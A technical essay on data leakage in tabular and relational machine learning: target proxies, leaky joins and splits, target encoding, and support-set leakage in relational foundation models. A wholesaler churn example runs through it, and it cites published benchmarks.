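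Suppose that days since the last order, computed from orders before 1 March, also reaches an AUROC of 0.85. The two columns look equally good on past cases. But in live use on 1 March, the closure reason is empty for all 1,000 customers, so every pair is tied and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Days since the last order should keep its 0.85 unless customers change their habits.

No threshold on the score would separate these two columns. Testing on later data would not separate them either, because the later records contain the same proxy. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) argued in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that leakage undermined the very high AUROC of a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure, even though the study had validated the model on unseen data from the following year.

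The columns differ in how their values are produced. For each one, the wholesaler should ask who fills it in, when, and whether it will be filled in for the customers the model scores in live use.

| Column | Who writes it | When | Value for live cases on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since last order | software, from order dates | with every order | yes, for anyone who has ordered |
| Closure reason | accounts clerk | when an account closes | no |
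| Half-year rebate | accounting software | July and January | only the rebate for July to December 2025 |
| Service code | account manager | at any time | only codes entered before 1 March |

A column like the rebate need not be deleted. On 1 March, the rebate for the second half of 2025 is a legitimate input, while the one for the first half of 2026 is a proxy. Whether a column is legitimate also depends on the question. If the wholesaler wanted to predict which former customers it could win back, the closure reason would be one of the best inputs, and every case would have one. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) similarly argues that banning information from the future is not enough, and that developers should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

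### Diagnosis codes in hospital records

The best-measured example is the set of standard diagnosis codes that American hospitals assign to each stay. Hospitals use the codes mainly for billing and complete them after the patient has gone home or died. A patient who arrives with stomach pain may turn out to have appendicitis, go into septic shock and have a cardiac arrest. Only the pain is on record on the first day, but the finished list of codes includes the cardiac arrest.

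Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well such codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs, "predict" death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The patient died in 8,417 of these admissions (2.0%). They split the data by admission date and removed from the test set anyone who was also in the training set.

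Three ordinary models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976 on the test set, better than published models that used the same database and many more kinds of input. Cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the codes most strongly linked to death. A minor injury to the cornea was also among the top 20 codes in one model, probably because staff record minor complaints when a patient is stable.

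The experiment shows that a model can score 0.97 from a list of codes that is not final until the stay is over, even with a careful split by date and by patient. It does not show how much of that score comes from leakage. Some codes, such as those for diabetes or a broken leg, describe conditions that doctors know about early on, and the study has no comparison model limited to those codes.

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted events within a hospital stay, and 37 of those (40.2%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. The review covers no private data, so the rate may be quite different in companies or other hospitals. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as bad in less well-documented data.

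The present-on-admission flag marks conditions the patient already had on arrival, but it does not show when they were recorded. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* relied on this flag to keep only diagnoses recognised at admission, and also advised excluding codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Ramadan and colleagues point out that, under the official coding rules, staff assign the flag after they assign the codes. They recommend using only the time at which the system stored the data.

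They also ask modellers to fix the prediction time in advance, to trace the origin of every candidate input with someone who knows the records, and to publish a short statement of when each kind of input becomes available. A company could adopt the statement with little change. The wholesaler's entry for the closure reason would be one line long, and it would have settled whether to use that column before anyone trained a model.

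### Faulty targets in public datasets

Proxies also appear in the public datasets that researchers use to compare models. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined datasets from OpenML, a large repository to which anyone can upload. One of the benchmarks they studied, published by Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2022, uses 45 OpenML datasets. Six of these contained target proxies, and an earlier audit had already found three of them.

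| Dataset | Fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016 | The task is to predict the tip, but the total amount paid, which includes the tip, is an input. | Usable without the total |
| sulfur | The data have two related targets, and one served as an input for the other. | Usable without the second target |
| Brazilian_houses | The inputs for total value include rent, property tax and fire insurance. | Usable without the three columns |
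| visualizing_soil | The benchmark used the wrong column as the target, which made the task trivial. | Still suspect |
| SGEMM_GPU_kernel_performance | Three of four target columns served as inputs. | The remaining inputs predict no better than chance |
| medical_charges | Every remaining input is a component of the payment to be predicted. | No inputs left |

For visualizing_soil, Tschalzev and colleagues restored the original target and kept the wrongly used one as an input. Tree-based models then beat neural networks by an unusually wide margin, so the team suspected further faults. Across the affected datasets, the proxies had inflated every model's score, and removing them often changed which model ranked first. A reader choosing between a tree-based model and a neural network could therefore have picked the wrong one, even though all the models had access to the same proxies.

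OpenML lets uploaders mark columns that a model should ignore, but for many datasets the marking is missing or incomplete. The taxi dataset's description told users to exclude the total, but skilled researchers missed the warning, as they did with the hospital codes. The auditors sensibly advise a closer look at any dataset on which all models score nearly perfectly, though such scores don't prove a leak. Every model they tested also solved the monks-problems-2 dataset perfectly, which they took as a sign that the task was too easy.

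### Completing a field in a business document

Deciding which columns to remove is hardest when the outcome is an ordinary column. When a clerk enters a sales order in SAP's software, the system suggests payment terms based on the fields already filled in and linked records. Gu and colleagues turned this kind of suggestion into 23 autocomplete tasks for RelBench v2. Each task specifies a target column and which columns are visible, and the model must fill in the target using only those columns and linked data from before the order.

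The benchmark has to hide the target and any column that restates it. The code reproduced in *Relatron* (2026) stores a table's removed columns separately and reads the labels from there, so those columns never enter the input. *RelGT-AC* (Jiang, 2026) instead sets the target and its related columns to zero on the row to be completed, but keeps their values on linked rows. The input therefore still includes the payment terms of a customer's earlier orders, which the clerk could also see.

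A column can be a valid target in one task but an improper input in another. One RelBench database has a column for whether a user marked an event as "interested" and another for "not interested". Each is the target of its own task, but users will rarely mark both, so neither column should be an input when the model predicts the other. The wholesaler could reasonably predict either delivery terms or shipping costs, but it would face the same problem because the software may compute the costs from the terms.

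Gu and colleagues manually choose which columns to remove, using domain knowledge and checking the training data for columns that correlate highly with the target. For example, they drop the text of Amazon reviews when the task is to predict star ratings.

This rule can miss columns. In a task to predict whether a clinical trial accepts adults, the text of the eligibility criteria remains an input, and it may contain a phrase such as "Age 18 or older". Jiang found that a model scored an AUROC of 85.4 when it could read the words and 75.4 when it treated each text as an arbitrary category. Jiang presents the gain as a success of the text encoder, and it may be one for an assistant that ticks boxes after someone has typed the criteria. But the task is much weaker than it looks as a test of whether a model can infer a missing field from linked tables. Inspection is even less likely to find a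 proxy that appears in only a few rows or is several joins away. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that real leaks may be of this kind, and that association with the target does not by itself imply leakage.

The rule can also remove too much. A shop that wanted to fill in a missing star rating would normally have the text of the review. Without it, the graph network's average error was 0.549 stars, while giving every review the median rating produced an error of 0.547. The task as published is close to impossible, and the score is little guide to how well the same model would do with the text. Similarly, shipping conditions may correlate closely with payment terms, but if the clerk always enters shipping conditions first, removing them makes the prediction harder in the test than in actual use.

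A better rule would keep only the fields that people fill in before the target. It would treat the review text and the eligibility criteria alike. But a finished record doesn't show the order in which its fields were filled in, so someone who knows the software has to supply it. Some systems also fill in several fields at once.

The most striking scores in RelBench v2 need the same check. On SAP's sales orders, the graph network predicted the plant that supplies an item with 99.5% accuracy and the shipping point with 98.4%. LightGBM, which used only the item's own row, reached 59.7% and 5.7%. This suggests that the row contains no obvious proxy, and Gu and colleagues attribute the graph network's advantage to the linked tables. Those tables may show that customers receive their goods from the same place every time, but they could also contain a field that the system fills in only after choosing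 the plant. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* reports a later experiment on the same data, but it does not independently establish when each suspicious field becomes available.

### Simple screens and their limits

A company with several hundred columns cannot investigate them all equally, so it needs a way to decide where to start. The quickest is to compute the AUROC of each column on its own and look first at those with extreme values. This would flag the closure reason, but also days since the last order, just as strongly.

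It also misses proxies that are rare or that work only in combination. If a "final deposit refunded" field is filled in for 10 of the 200 lapsed customers and nobody else, its AUROC is only 0.525, yet a model can use it to identify those ten with certainty. In the taxi data, the total amount is only loosely related to the tip, because the total also rises with the length of the journey. A model that also has the fare and the other charges can subtract them from the total and recover the tip almost exactly.

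Another screen compares how often a column is filled in across groups of customers. The closure reason is filled in for 70% of past customers who lapsed, but for none of those who did not lapse and none of the customers the wholesaler wants to score today. The gap between the lapsed customers and those to be scored is the warning sign. If the company has dated copies of its tables, it can also check the same customers before and after they lapsed. A column that is filled in only afterwards is almost certainly a proxy for the outcome.

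Fill rates can't be used to detect leakage in a column that always has a value, such as the rebate or the account status. An empty cell can also be a proxy for the outcome, so it helps to check whether a column is empty more often for either outcome. In the hospital admission study, 2,619 patients had the diagnosis "Unspecified", and about 80% of them had been admitted. The researchers traced this to an old policy that let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient.

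The third screen is to remove a column, retrain the model and see how far the score falls. This shows how much the model depended on the column. A large fall is as likely for a good predictor as for a proxy, and a small one may mean only that the model now uses another proxy. If the wholesaler removes the closure reason but leaves the date of the final invoice, the score will hardly move, so related columns have to be removed together. Detectors that attribute predictions to individual columns avoid the retraining, but they also measure only how much the model relies on a column, not whether the column is legitimate to use.

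Removing whole groups of columns does not always give a clear answer either. *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring* describes a model that sorts industrial steam valves into six states, using labels that come from engineering rules. The researchers first removed the columns most obviously tied to the labels (leaving 108), then a group of possible proxies (leaving 81). Macro-F1 fell substantially at the second step. They could not tell whether they had removed leaks or real information about the valves, and concluded that only labels from an independent source would settle the question. The wholesaler is in a better position because its label comes from the orders table and does not depend on anyone's judgement.

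## Contamination through joins

Join-induced contamination occurs when a row receives information about the outcome from other rows, which can happen even when every column is clean and every date is correct. Customers share account managers, delivery addresses and owners, so a join or a model that follows the keys carries information from one customer to another. Testing on later data prevents some of this contamination, but many projects still split their rows at random.

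### Rows copied by a join

If an analyst joins the customers table to the orders table without summarising the orders first, the result has one row per order. A customer with 12 orders becomes 12 rows with the same region, joining date, credit limit and label. The analyst then puts a random 80% of the rows into training and the rest into the test set. The chance that a test row from this customer has none of the other 11 rows in training is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 49 million. Even for a customer with three orders, a test row has at least one matching customer row in training 96% of the time. The model can identify the customer from the joining date and credit limit and output the memorised label.

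The join also changes what the score measures. If 200 of 1,000 customers lapsed after placing 3 orders each, and the other 800 placed 12 each, the joined table has 600 rows for lapsed customers and 9,600 for the rest. The lapse rate falls from 20% of customers to 5.9% of rows, and customers with many orders dominate the score.

The remedy is to keep exactly one row per customer and prediction time, which can be checked by counting the rows after every join. *Hippasus* (2026) describes a system that adds columns from linked tables and enforces this by keeping only the first linked row for each key. The system then removes the key columns so that identifiers cannot leak. But one order is a poor substitute for a customer's history, and which order comes first depends on how the table is sorted. If the newest comes first, it may fall in the outcome window. It is better for the wholesaler to summarise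 all orders placed before the prediction time.

### Linked customers on both sides of a split

Two rows can share an outcome without being copies. Suppose one person owns two restaurants and closes both in April, so both are labelled "yes" in the task rows of 1 March. If a random split puts one restaurant in training and the other in the test set, the model can infer the second closure from the first through their common billing address. In live use on 1 March, neither closure would be known. The same happens in consumer data when two members of a household move away together. A split by date prevents this, because rows with the same prediction time all go to either training or test.

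Searching for duplicate examples often misses individual rows shared between training and test data. *TRL-Bench* (2026) reports an audit of 16 datasets for record linkage, the task of deciding whether two rows from different tables describe the same thing. Each example is a pair of rows, and at most 0.02% of pairs occurred in both training and test data. But each row belongs to many pairs. In 11 of the datasets, more than half of the test rows from both tables had already appeared in training or validation pairs, and in one of these the share was about 95%.

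*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time series, explains that a model can pass a test by recognising the source instead of the class if the same person, device or recording session contributes to both the training and test data. Software can find exact duplicates by comparing values, but it can find a shared source only if someone recorded it. The audit therefore marks each split as leaking, clean or unknown. A company can do the same for each key in its database. The database records more of these links than most research datasets do, but it may not show that two restaurants have the same owner.

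Records shared across a split don't always raise the score. In the 2026 study *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, researchers working with a graph of papers, claims and evidence expected a model to score higher if claims from the same paper appeared on both sides of the split. When they repeated the test with all of each paper's claims on one side, the AUROC changed by only 0.0003. Running both splits takes little effort, so a company can measure the effect instead of assuming it.

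### Averages of the outcome within a group

Whether target encoding leaks depends on which labels go into the departure rate of each manager's customers. Suppose a manager has five customers, A to E, and A and B left. The table shows four ways to calculate the encoded value.

| Customer | Outcome | Plain mean | Mean without own label | Out-of-fold mean | Ordered mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
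| B | left | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | stayed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| D | stayed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| E | stayed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The plain mean is 0.4 for all five customers, so it does not distinguish them. It still leaks the label when customers of different managers are compared, because each customer's own label makes up a fifth of the value. Suppose managers have no influence and 20% of all customers leave. With five customers per manager, the average group mean is (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36 for customers who left and 0.16 for those who stayed. A model trained on this column would learn a manager effect that does not exist. The leak grows as groups shrink. With two customers per manager and half of all customers leaving, the column has an AUROC of 0.875 on the rows that produced it, although it has no predictive value for new customers.

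The effect on the test score depends on whose labels went into the mean. If the analyst used only training labels, the test score is accurate but the model is poor, because it relies on a column that does not work for new customers. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case, in which every category occurs once, and the model classifies the training data perfectly but gets only half of the test cases right. If the analyst calculated the mean before setting the test set aside, the mean also includes test labels, which makes the score too high.

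Leaving out each customer's own label does not solve the problem, because the resulting value reveals the label exactly within the group. For A and B, one of the four other customers left, which gives 0.25. For C, D and E, two of the four left, which gives 0.5. Any threshold between the two values perfectly separates the customers who left, who have the lower value, from those who stayed. Prokhorenkova and colleagues show that this happens in general when all rows share one category.

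With many managers, the model must also identify the manager, because a customer who stayed also gets 0.25 if their manager lost one of five customers. It usually can in a linked database, where the manager's name and office are one hop away. In live use there is no label to leave out, so every customer of this manager gets 0.4. A model that learned a threshold of 0.375 would predict that all of them will stay.

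Out-of-fold encoding is a common remedy, which *TabPrep* (2026) describes for categories with many values:

1. Divide the training rows into several parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, calculate the category means from the other folds only.
3. Give each row the mean calculated without its fold.

In the table, A and C form one fold and B, D and E the other. A and C get the share of departures among B, D and E, which is one in three, and B, D and E get the share among A and C, which is one in two. Customers in the same fold have the same value whether they left or stayed. Some leakage remains, because the fold with the higher share of departures gets the lower value, but it weakens as groups grow. Managers who don't appear in the other folds need a default value, usually the overall mean. *TabDAG* (2026) warns that this mean must also come from the other folds, or the row's own label leaks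 back into the feature. With 1,000 customers, one label moves the overall mean by at most a thousandth, so this matters mostly in small tables.

CatBoost, an open-source library for boosted decision trees, uses ordered encoding instead. It puts the training rows in a random order and calculates each row's value from the rows before it:

value = (earlier departures in the category + a × p) / (earlier rows in the category + a)

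Here p is a starting guess, such as the overall departure rate, and a is the weight of that guess. The table uses the order C, D, A, B, E, with a = 1 and p = 0.2. One of the three customers before B left, so B gets (1 + 0.2) / (3 + 1) = 0.30. No threshold on these values separates the customers who left from those who stayed. Values early in the order are noisy because they rest on few labels, so CatBoost uses different random orders at different stages of training.

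A random order prevents only the leakage of a row's own label. A row dated September 2025 could still use labels from December 2025. The wholesaler has real dates, so for each task row it can calculate the manager's rate from labels whose outcome windows had closed by that row's date. This excludes the row's own label and later ones, and the same calculation works in live use.

### Measured effects of five leaks

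The best controlled comparison is Ankit Sharma's benchmark in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*. It tests five leaks on eight datasets, two of them synthetic, using logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests. Sharma split each dataset at random into training and test rows five times and ran every model on every split with and without each leak, giving 600 paired comparisons.

| Leak | What the leaky run did | Mean change in AUROC, in points | 95% interval |
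|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | averaged the labels of each category over all rows, test rows included | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection | chose the best columns using the labels of all rows | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Duplicates | copied 20% of the test rows, with labels, into training | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling | standardised columns using all rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
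| Imputation | filled gaps with medians of all rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The encoded category was random and unrelated to the outcome, so any gain from it was false. The feature selection runs also added at least 150 columns of noise to each dataset. The first three leaks use test labels, either directly or by copying rows, while scaling and imputation use only the inputs.

The effects behind these averages vary widely by model and dataset. Duplicates raised the score of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by only 0.65, whereas feature selection raised the score of logistic regression more. Target encoding added 9.79 points on one survey dataset but almost nothing on a wine dataset where the AUROC without leakage was already 0.997.

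Sharma also varied the size of the random categories, using logistic regression only:

| Rows per category | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gain in AUROC, in points | 5.87 | 2.87 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The decline follows from the arithmetic above, since one label has a weight of about one half in a category of two and one fiftieth in a category of fifty. If most of the wholesaler's delivery addresses have one or two customers and most managers have fifty, averaging outcomes by address is much riskier than averaging them by manager.

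The benchmark's main limit is that it used only random splits, not splits by date or entity. None of its datasets has linked tables. It covers yes-or-no outcomes and older kinds of model, and several of its tasks were too easy for leakage to inflate scores. Its leak-free runs encoded each training row without using that row's own label, which can itself mislead a model, so some of the measured gaps may be slightly off. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found a similar gain of 2.1 points from target encoding on 1,208 datasets.

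The ranking of the leaks is therefore more useful than the exact figures, and the wholesaler cannot correct its own score by subtracting 2.42 points. The figure for duplicates is probably too low for a careless one-to-many join, because such a join puts near-copies of almost every test row into training, while Sharma copied only a fifth of the test rows.

### Paths that lead back to the target

Models that follow keys automatically can reach a label without any encoding. From customer 1041, the first hop leads to the account manager, and the second leads back to the customers table, where it can reach the manager's other customers and customer 1041 itself. Xu and colleagues point out that such paths make rows of the target table depend on each other.

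Leakage through joins is most dangerous when the outcome is an ordinary column, such as the payment terms of an order. A path from the order to the customer and back to the same order would then give the model the value it has to predict. *Supervised Learning on Relational Databases with Graph Neural Networks* (2020) therefore requires a database with the target values already removed. Another safeguard is to restrict the paths. The encoder in *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* follows only paths that visit each table at most once, so none of them returns to the target table.

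Both rules also discard other rows' labels, which may be useful. Research on graphs offers a way to keep some of them as inputs. *Label-Enhanced Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Node Classification* (2022) reports that a model trained with every node linked to its own label copies that label, and then fails on test nodes that have no such link. In each round of training, the paper's method therefore picks a random subset of labelled nodes for the model to predict and uses only the remaining labels as inputs. *Why Propagate Alone?* (2021) analyses the same method, known as the label trick, and explains that without it the model could minimise its training error by copying.

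A link can reveal the label even if no column stores it. In the graph of papers and claims mentioned above, the task was to predict which of two types of link joined a piece of evidence to a claim. Each piece of evidence had exactly one link, and the network processed the two types with different weights, so its output revealed the type. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* reports an AUROC of 1.0000 with these links left in the graph and 0.8535 with them removed in both directions, about the same as a simple similarity measure. A business database can have the same flaw if, for example, the wholesaler keeps a separate table of closed accounts with a key to the customers table. A linked row then reveals the outcome even when all its other columns are blank.

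A linked row may also hold a summary of the labels. For example, the account managers table might have a column for the number of accounts each manager lost this year. If the task is to predict which accounts are lost this year, that column is the group mean of the labels multiplied by the group size. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* models this case as a column on a linked row whose value depends on the labels of all target rows linked to that row.

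### Earlier labels of neighbours

A model can use some labels from other customers without leakage. If several of a manager's customers left last autumn, the wholesaler knows this on 1 March and may use it. Xu and Wipf (2026), in *Parameter-Free Encoders Remain Viable for RDB Foundation Models*, require that labels used from the rows around a target have earlier time stamps than the target row and exclude the target's own label.

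A neighbour's label, like a customer's own past labels, needs a time stamp showing when it became known. On 1 March the wholesaler may therefore use a neighbour's label only if its outcome window has closed. This rules out the labels of other customers in task rows dated 1 March.

NAVIS, the leading method on the network benchmark that Wang and colleagues audited, used labels that were not yet available at prediction time. One of its inputs combined the labels of other nodes at the same query time. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with the latest labels already available, the score changed by less than 0.001 on the two datasets where they measured this, so the leak had hardly helped. In the same audit, most of the false gain from releasing labels early came from the labels closest in time to the target. On one dataset, withholding the labels for the last two days before the target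 day removed about 90% of that gain.

In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Dwivedi and Gust (2026) used RelBench to test how much legitimate neighbour labels help. They found related entities by following foreign keys until the path returned to the target's own table. They weighted each entity by the number of records it shared with the target, giving less weight to records shared by many entities. They kept up to 100 related entities per prediction and used only labels observed strictly before the prediction time. To check this filter, they added later labels to the data and confirmed that the model's inputs did not change.

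Adding the target entity's own past labels and the latest label of each related entity raised average AUROC by 0.51 points on eight classification tasks from the first RelBench and by 0.02 points on four from the second. The gain on regression tasks was close to zero. One likely reason for these small gains is that summaries of the linked tables already contained most of the same information. In a model without these summaries, the labels added 2.8 to 4.1 points on selected tasks. Labels from related entities helped most in predicting clinical trial outcomes, by up to 1.67 points. Each trial is new, so the only past labels available are those of related entities.

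A neighbour's label can also make the same label either more or less likely for the target. Customers of a manager who has just lost several accounts may be more likely to leave because the service is bad, or less likely because the manager now gives them more attention. Xu and Wipf prove that a pretrained component that receives only the target's surroundings cannot always determine which pattern applies. They construct databases in which the surroundings fit two opposite rules equally well, so any fixed model does no better than chance. The remedy is to calculate several summaries of the neighbours' labels and have the in-context model select among them using labelled examples from the wholesaler's own data.

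### Splitting by entity

A split by entity puts all of a customer's rows in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on customers absent from its training data. The wholesaler does not need this for its quarterly forecasts, because the same customers recur in live use. Testing only on new customers would measure performance on a different task and probably give too low a score.

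The answer changes if the wholesaler wants to assess new applicants for credit or sell the model to another company. The test cases should then be new in the same way as the live ones. If most new accounts will be branches of chains it already supplies, splitting by customer is enough. If it expects new chains, all branches of a chain must go in the same split. Separating customers along every link is rarely possible, because in a database with a products table almost all of them are connected through shared purchases.

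Sometimes no key links related records. Criminals build many phishing websites with the same kit, but it is often unclear which sites share one. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, therefore excludes test pages that are too similar to training pages. The wholesaler could similarly compare telephone numbers and addresses to find restaurants with two customer numbers.

Evidence from biochemistry shows that the choice of split can affect the score. *Refnd* (2026) presents a splitting method that keeps related samples together and tests it on predicting the potency of antimicrobial peptides, many of which are close relatives. The scores were lower than with a random split, as expected if the random split leaked. However, a lower score is not necessarily closer to the accuracy in use, because a split can also be harder than the real task.

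An easier option is to leave the training data unchanged and filter the test set, as *TRL-Bench* does by keeping only test pairs in which neither row appeared in training or validation. The wholesaler could report one score for all test customers and another for those absent from training. The second group may be small. In RelBench's Amazon task, only about 12% of test customers are new (roughly 42,000 of 351,885). New customers also have short histories, so the model may score lower on them because it has less information, rather than because it memorised the known customers. Comparing them with known customers whose histories are equally short would help separate the two explanations.

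Splitting by entity does not replace splitting by date. If half of the customers are in the training set and the other half in the test set, both halves cover the same months. A price rise in January that drove many customers away would affect the training labels, although nobody predicting in December could have known about it.

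## In-context examples with columns the query lacks

A target proxy such as the closure reason can mislead an in-context model even though nobody trains that model on the wholesaler's data. Suppose the wholesaler uses such a model on 1 March 2026 to predict which customers will lapse. It builds the support set from customers as of 1 December, with their labels, but copies their other columns from the current customers table. Most of those who lapsed over the winter now have a closure reason, and those who stayed have none, so the model associates a closure reason with lapsing. The customers it must predict all have open accounts and no closure reason, so it predicts that they will all stay.

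A conventionally trained model would learn the same useless rule from these rows, but its developers train it once and can examine it before use, whereas the user of an in-context model picks new examples for each question. Careful pretraining does not prevent the problem, because it comes from the examples. The software may not raise an error, since relational foundation models accept tables with any set of columns.

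### Three ways to test the same model

Whether a test reveals this fault depends on which rows contain the leaked column. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 customers in the support set lapsed, and 140 of those have a closure reason. Of the 1,000 customers to predict, 200 will lapse. Without the column, the model uses order history, correctly identifies 100 of the 200 and wrongly flags 100 others. With the column, assume the model uses only the closure reason.

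| Condition | Customers flagged | Lapsing customers found | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support and query both clean | 200 | 100 | 80% | 0.69 |
| Support leaky, query clean | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Support and query both leaky | 140 | 140 | 94% | 0.89 |

If the wholesaler tests the model in July on the task rows of 1 March, using the columns as they stand in July, both the support set and the queries contain closure reasons, and macro-F1 is 0.89. In live use on 1 March, only the support set contains them, and macro-F1 is 0.44, the same as for predicting that nobody leaves. Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it is 80% whether the support set is clean or leaky.

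Real models use several columns, so the loss will often be smaller than in this example. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested how tabular models perform when the available columns change. Most performed poorly, and the loss grew linearly with the importance of the affected columns. A column that restates the outcome is likely to be the most important one in the support set, so losing it should be close to the worst case.

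### The SAP experiments

SAP staff published two studies of this mismatch in September 2026, both titled *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*. The smaller study, subtitled *Impact, Detection, and Mitigation*, examines mainly one pipeline on five RelBench tasks. The larger one compares five pipelines on 13 yes-or-no tasks from four RelBench databases.

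In each pipeline, an encoder turns the rows around a target row, such as a user's visits and searches, into a list of 512 numbers. A tabular foundation model then takes the lists and labels of the training and validation rows as its support set and predicts the labels of the test rows. The parameters of both models stay fixed during the experiment.

| Pipeline | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
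| Baseline | Encoder: Griffin, a graph network with four rounds of message passing, pretrained on real databases. Predictor: TabPFN |
| MP-8 | Eight rounds of message passing |
| PluRel | Griffin pretrained on artificial databases |
| TabICL | TabICLv2 as the predictor |
| Bimodal | A different encoder, based on attention |

The experiment used 20 extra columns calculated from the labels, with 14 on the target table, three on a table one hop away and three on a table two hops away. Some columns copy the label exactly, as a number or as text. Others hold the wrong label in some rows or are blank in half of the rows. At one hop, each linked row receives the label of its target row. At two hops, each row receives the average label of all the target rows that lead to it. To compare distances fairly, the researchers tested the same three designs on the target table itself, at one hop and at two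 hops. They then tested all 20 columns together.

They added these columns to the support rows only and deleted the values and column names from the queries. The wholesaler's case is slightly different because its live customers have a closure reason column, but it is empty. An empty cell looks like the record of a customer who stayed, so the errors should all be customers who leave but were predicted to stay. The effect of deleting a column from the encoder's input is harder to predict.

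As a check in the smaller study, simple decision trees with the leaked columns in both training and test data reached a macro-F1 of 1.0 on all five tasks. A company that tested a model only this way would see no errors.

### How much the scores changed

When only the support set had the leaked columns, the median absolute change in macro-F1 across the 13 tasks was 0.02 to 0.11 with three columns at hop zero and 0.06 to 0.16 with all 20, depending on the pipeline. With columns one or two hops away, the median rounded to zero.

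The medians hide large differences between tasks, as these baseline results show:

| Task | Clean macro-F1 | Change with three columns at hop zero | Change with all 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| searchstream-click (will a search lead to a click?) | 1.000 | −0.645 | −0.799 |
| eligibilities-adult (does a trial accept adults?) | 0.483 | −0.295 | −0.421 |
| paper-citation (will a paper be cited?) | 0.672 | −0.073 | −0.183 |
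| user-repeat (will a user attend another event?) | 0.632 | −0.120 | −0.128 |
| study-outcome (will a trial succeed?) | 0.514 | −0.144 | −0.004 |
| user-clicks (will a user click on ads?) | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The task with the largest drop, searchstream-click, is also the least trustworthy. All five pipelines scored a perfect 1.000 on it with clean data, while the fully trained graph network of Gu and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 55.9 out of 100. The supposedly clean input may already have contained the answer, or the sampled test rows may all have had the same label, in which case a constant guess would be perfect. The median is not sensitive to this one task, but the study's most dramatic figures come from it.

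The zeros are not evidence of robustness. On seven of the 13 tasks, all five pipelines had identical clean scores, and most of those scores are about what a model would get by always predicting the more common class. In user-clicks, only 1.54% of test users belong to the positive class, so if a model already predicts the negative class for everyone, its score has little room to fall. Macro-F1 also depends only on the final yes-or-no predictions, so it cannot show whether the leak changed how the model ranked the users. AUROC would have shown this, but neither study reports it for the predictions.

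No pipeline was consistently safer than the others. PluRel had the smallest median change at hop zero (0.02) and the largest with all 20 columns (0.16), whereas TabICL had 0.06 in both conditions. When predicting whether users mark an event as "not interested", all pipelines initially predicted the majority class. With all 20 columns in the support set, TabICL kept doing so, while PluRel switched almost entirely to the other class.

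Research on the predictors may explain such jumps. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it took a weighted vote among the support rows most similar to each query, with most of the weight on a handful of rows. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the support rows of each class and chose the class whose average is nearest to the query. A column that only the support rows have moves them away from the query. TabPFN's answer then depends on which few rows still look similar, and TabICL's on which class average moved away less. Neither answer is necessarily right, and many queries may be assigned the same class. This is only a partial explanation, because the encoder also affects the result and the smaller SAP study used a later version of TabPFN.

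The experiments also do not separate the effect of leaked information from the effect of having different columns in the support set and the query. One of the 14 columns on the target table held the correct label with a probability of only 50%, which gives no information about a yes-or-no outcome. Yet each of the 14, added on its own, changed macro-F1 by more than 0.05 on at least one task. Part of the measured effect therefore probably comes from the mismatch itself. If so, the wholesaler should also worry about columns that leak nothing if only its past customers have them.

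### Why distant columns mattered less

The weak effects at one and two hops have three causes, and none of them is a general protection.

The main safeguard is the date filter. The software skips any link dated at or after the prediction time, so a leaked column has no effect if it sits on rows the model never reads. The team found that the first link was usable at or near 0% of the time on five of the 13 tasks, about 4% on the two event-interest tasks and about 91% on study-outcome. The filter would not stop a leak in the wholesaler's account managers table, which has no dates.

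Sampling also reduces exposure, because the encoder reads only a limited number of linked rows (nine per step in these experiments) and may miss the leaked ones. Averaging can obscure the label too. On study-outcome, the two-hop average indicated the correct label only about 65% of the time.

Some one- and two-hop columns may therefore have been ineffective only because of how these databases are built. In a company with undated linked tables and small groups, the same columns could have a much larger effect.

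### Why a leak can raise the score

On study-outcome, three leaked columns at hop zero lowered the baseline's macro-F1 but raised that of the other four pipelines, by up to 0.149 for Bimodal. The queries did not contain these columns, so the gains are not evidence that the pipelines made good use of the leak.

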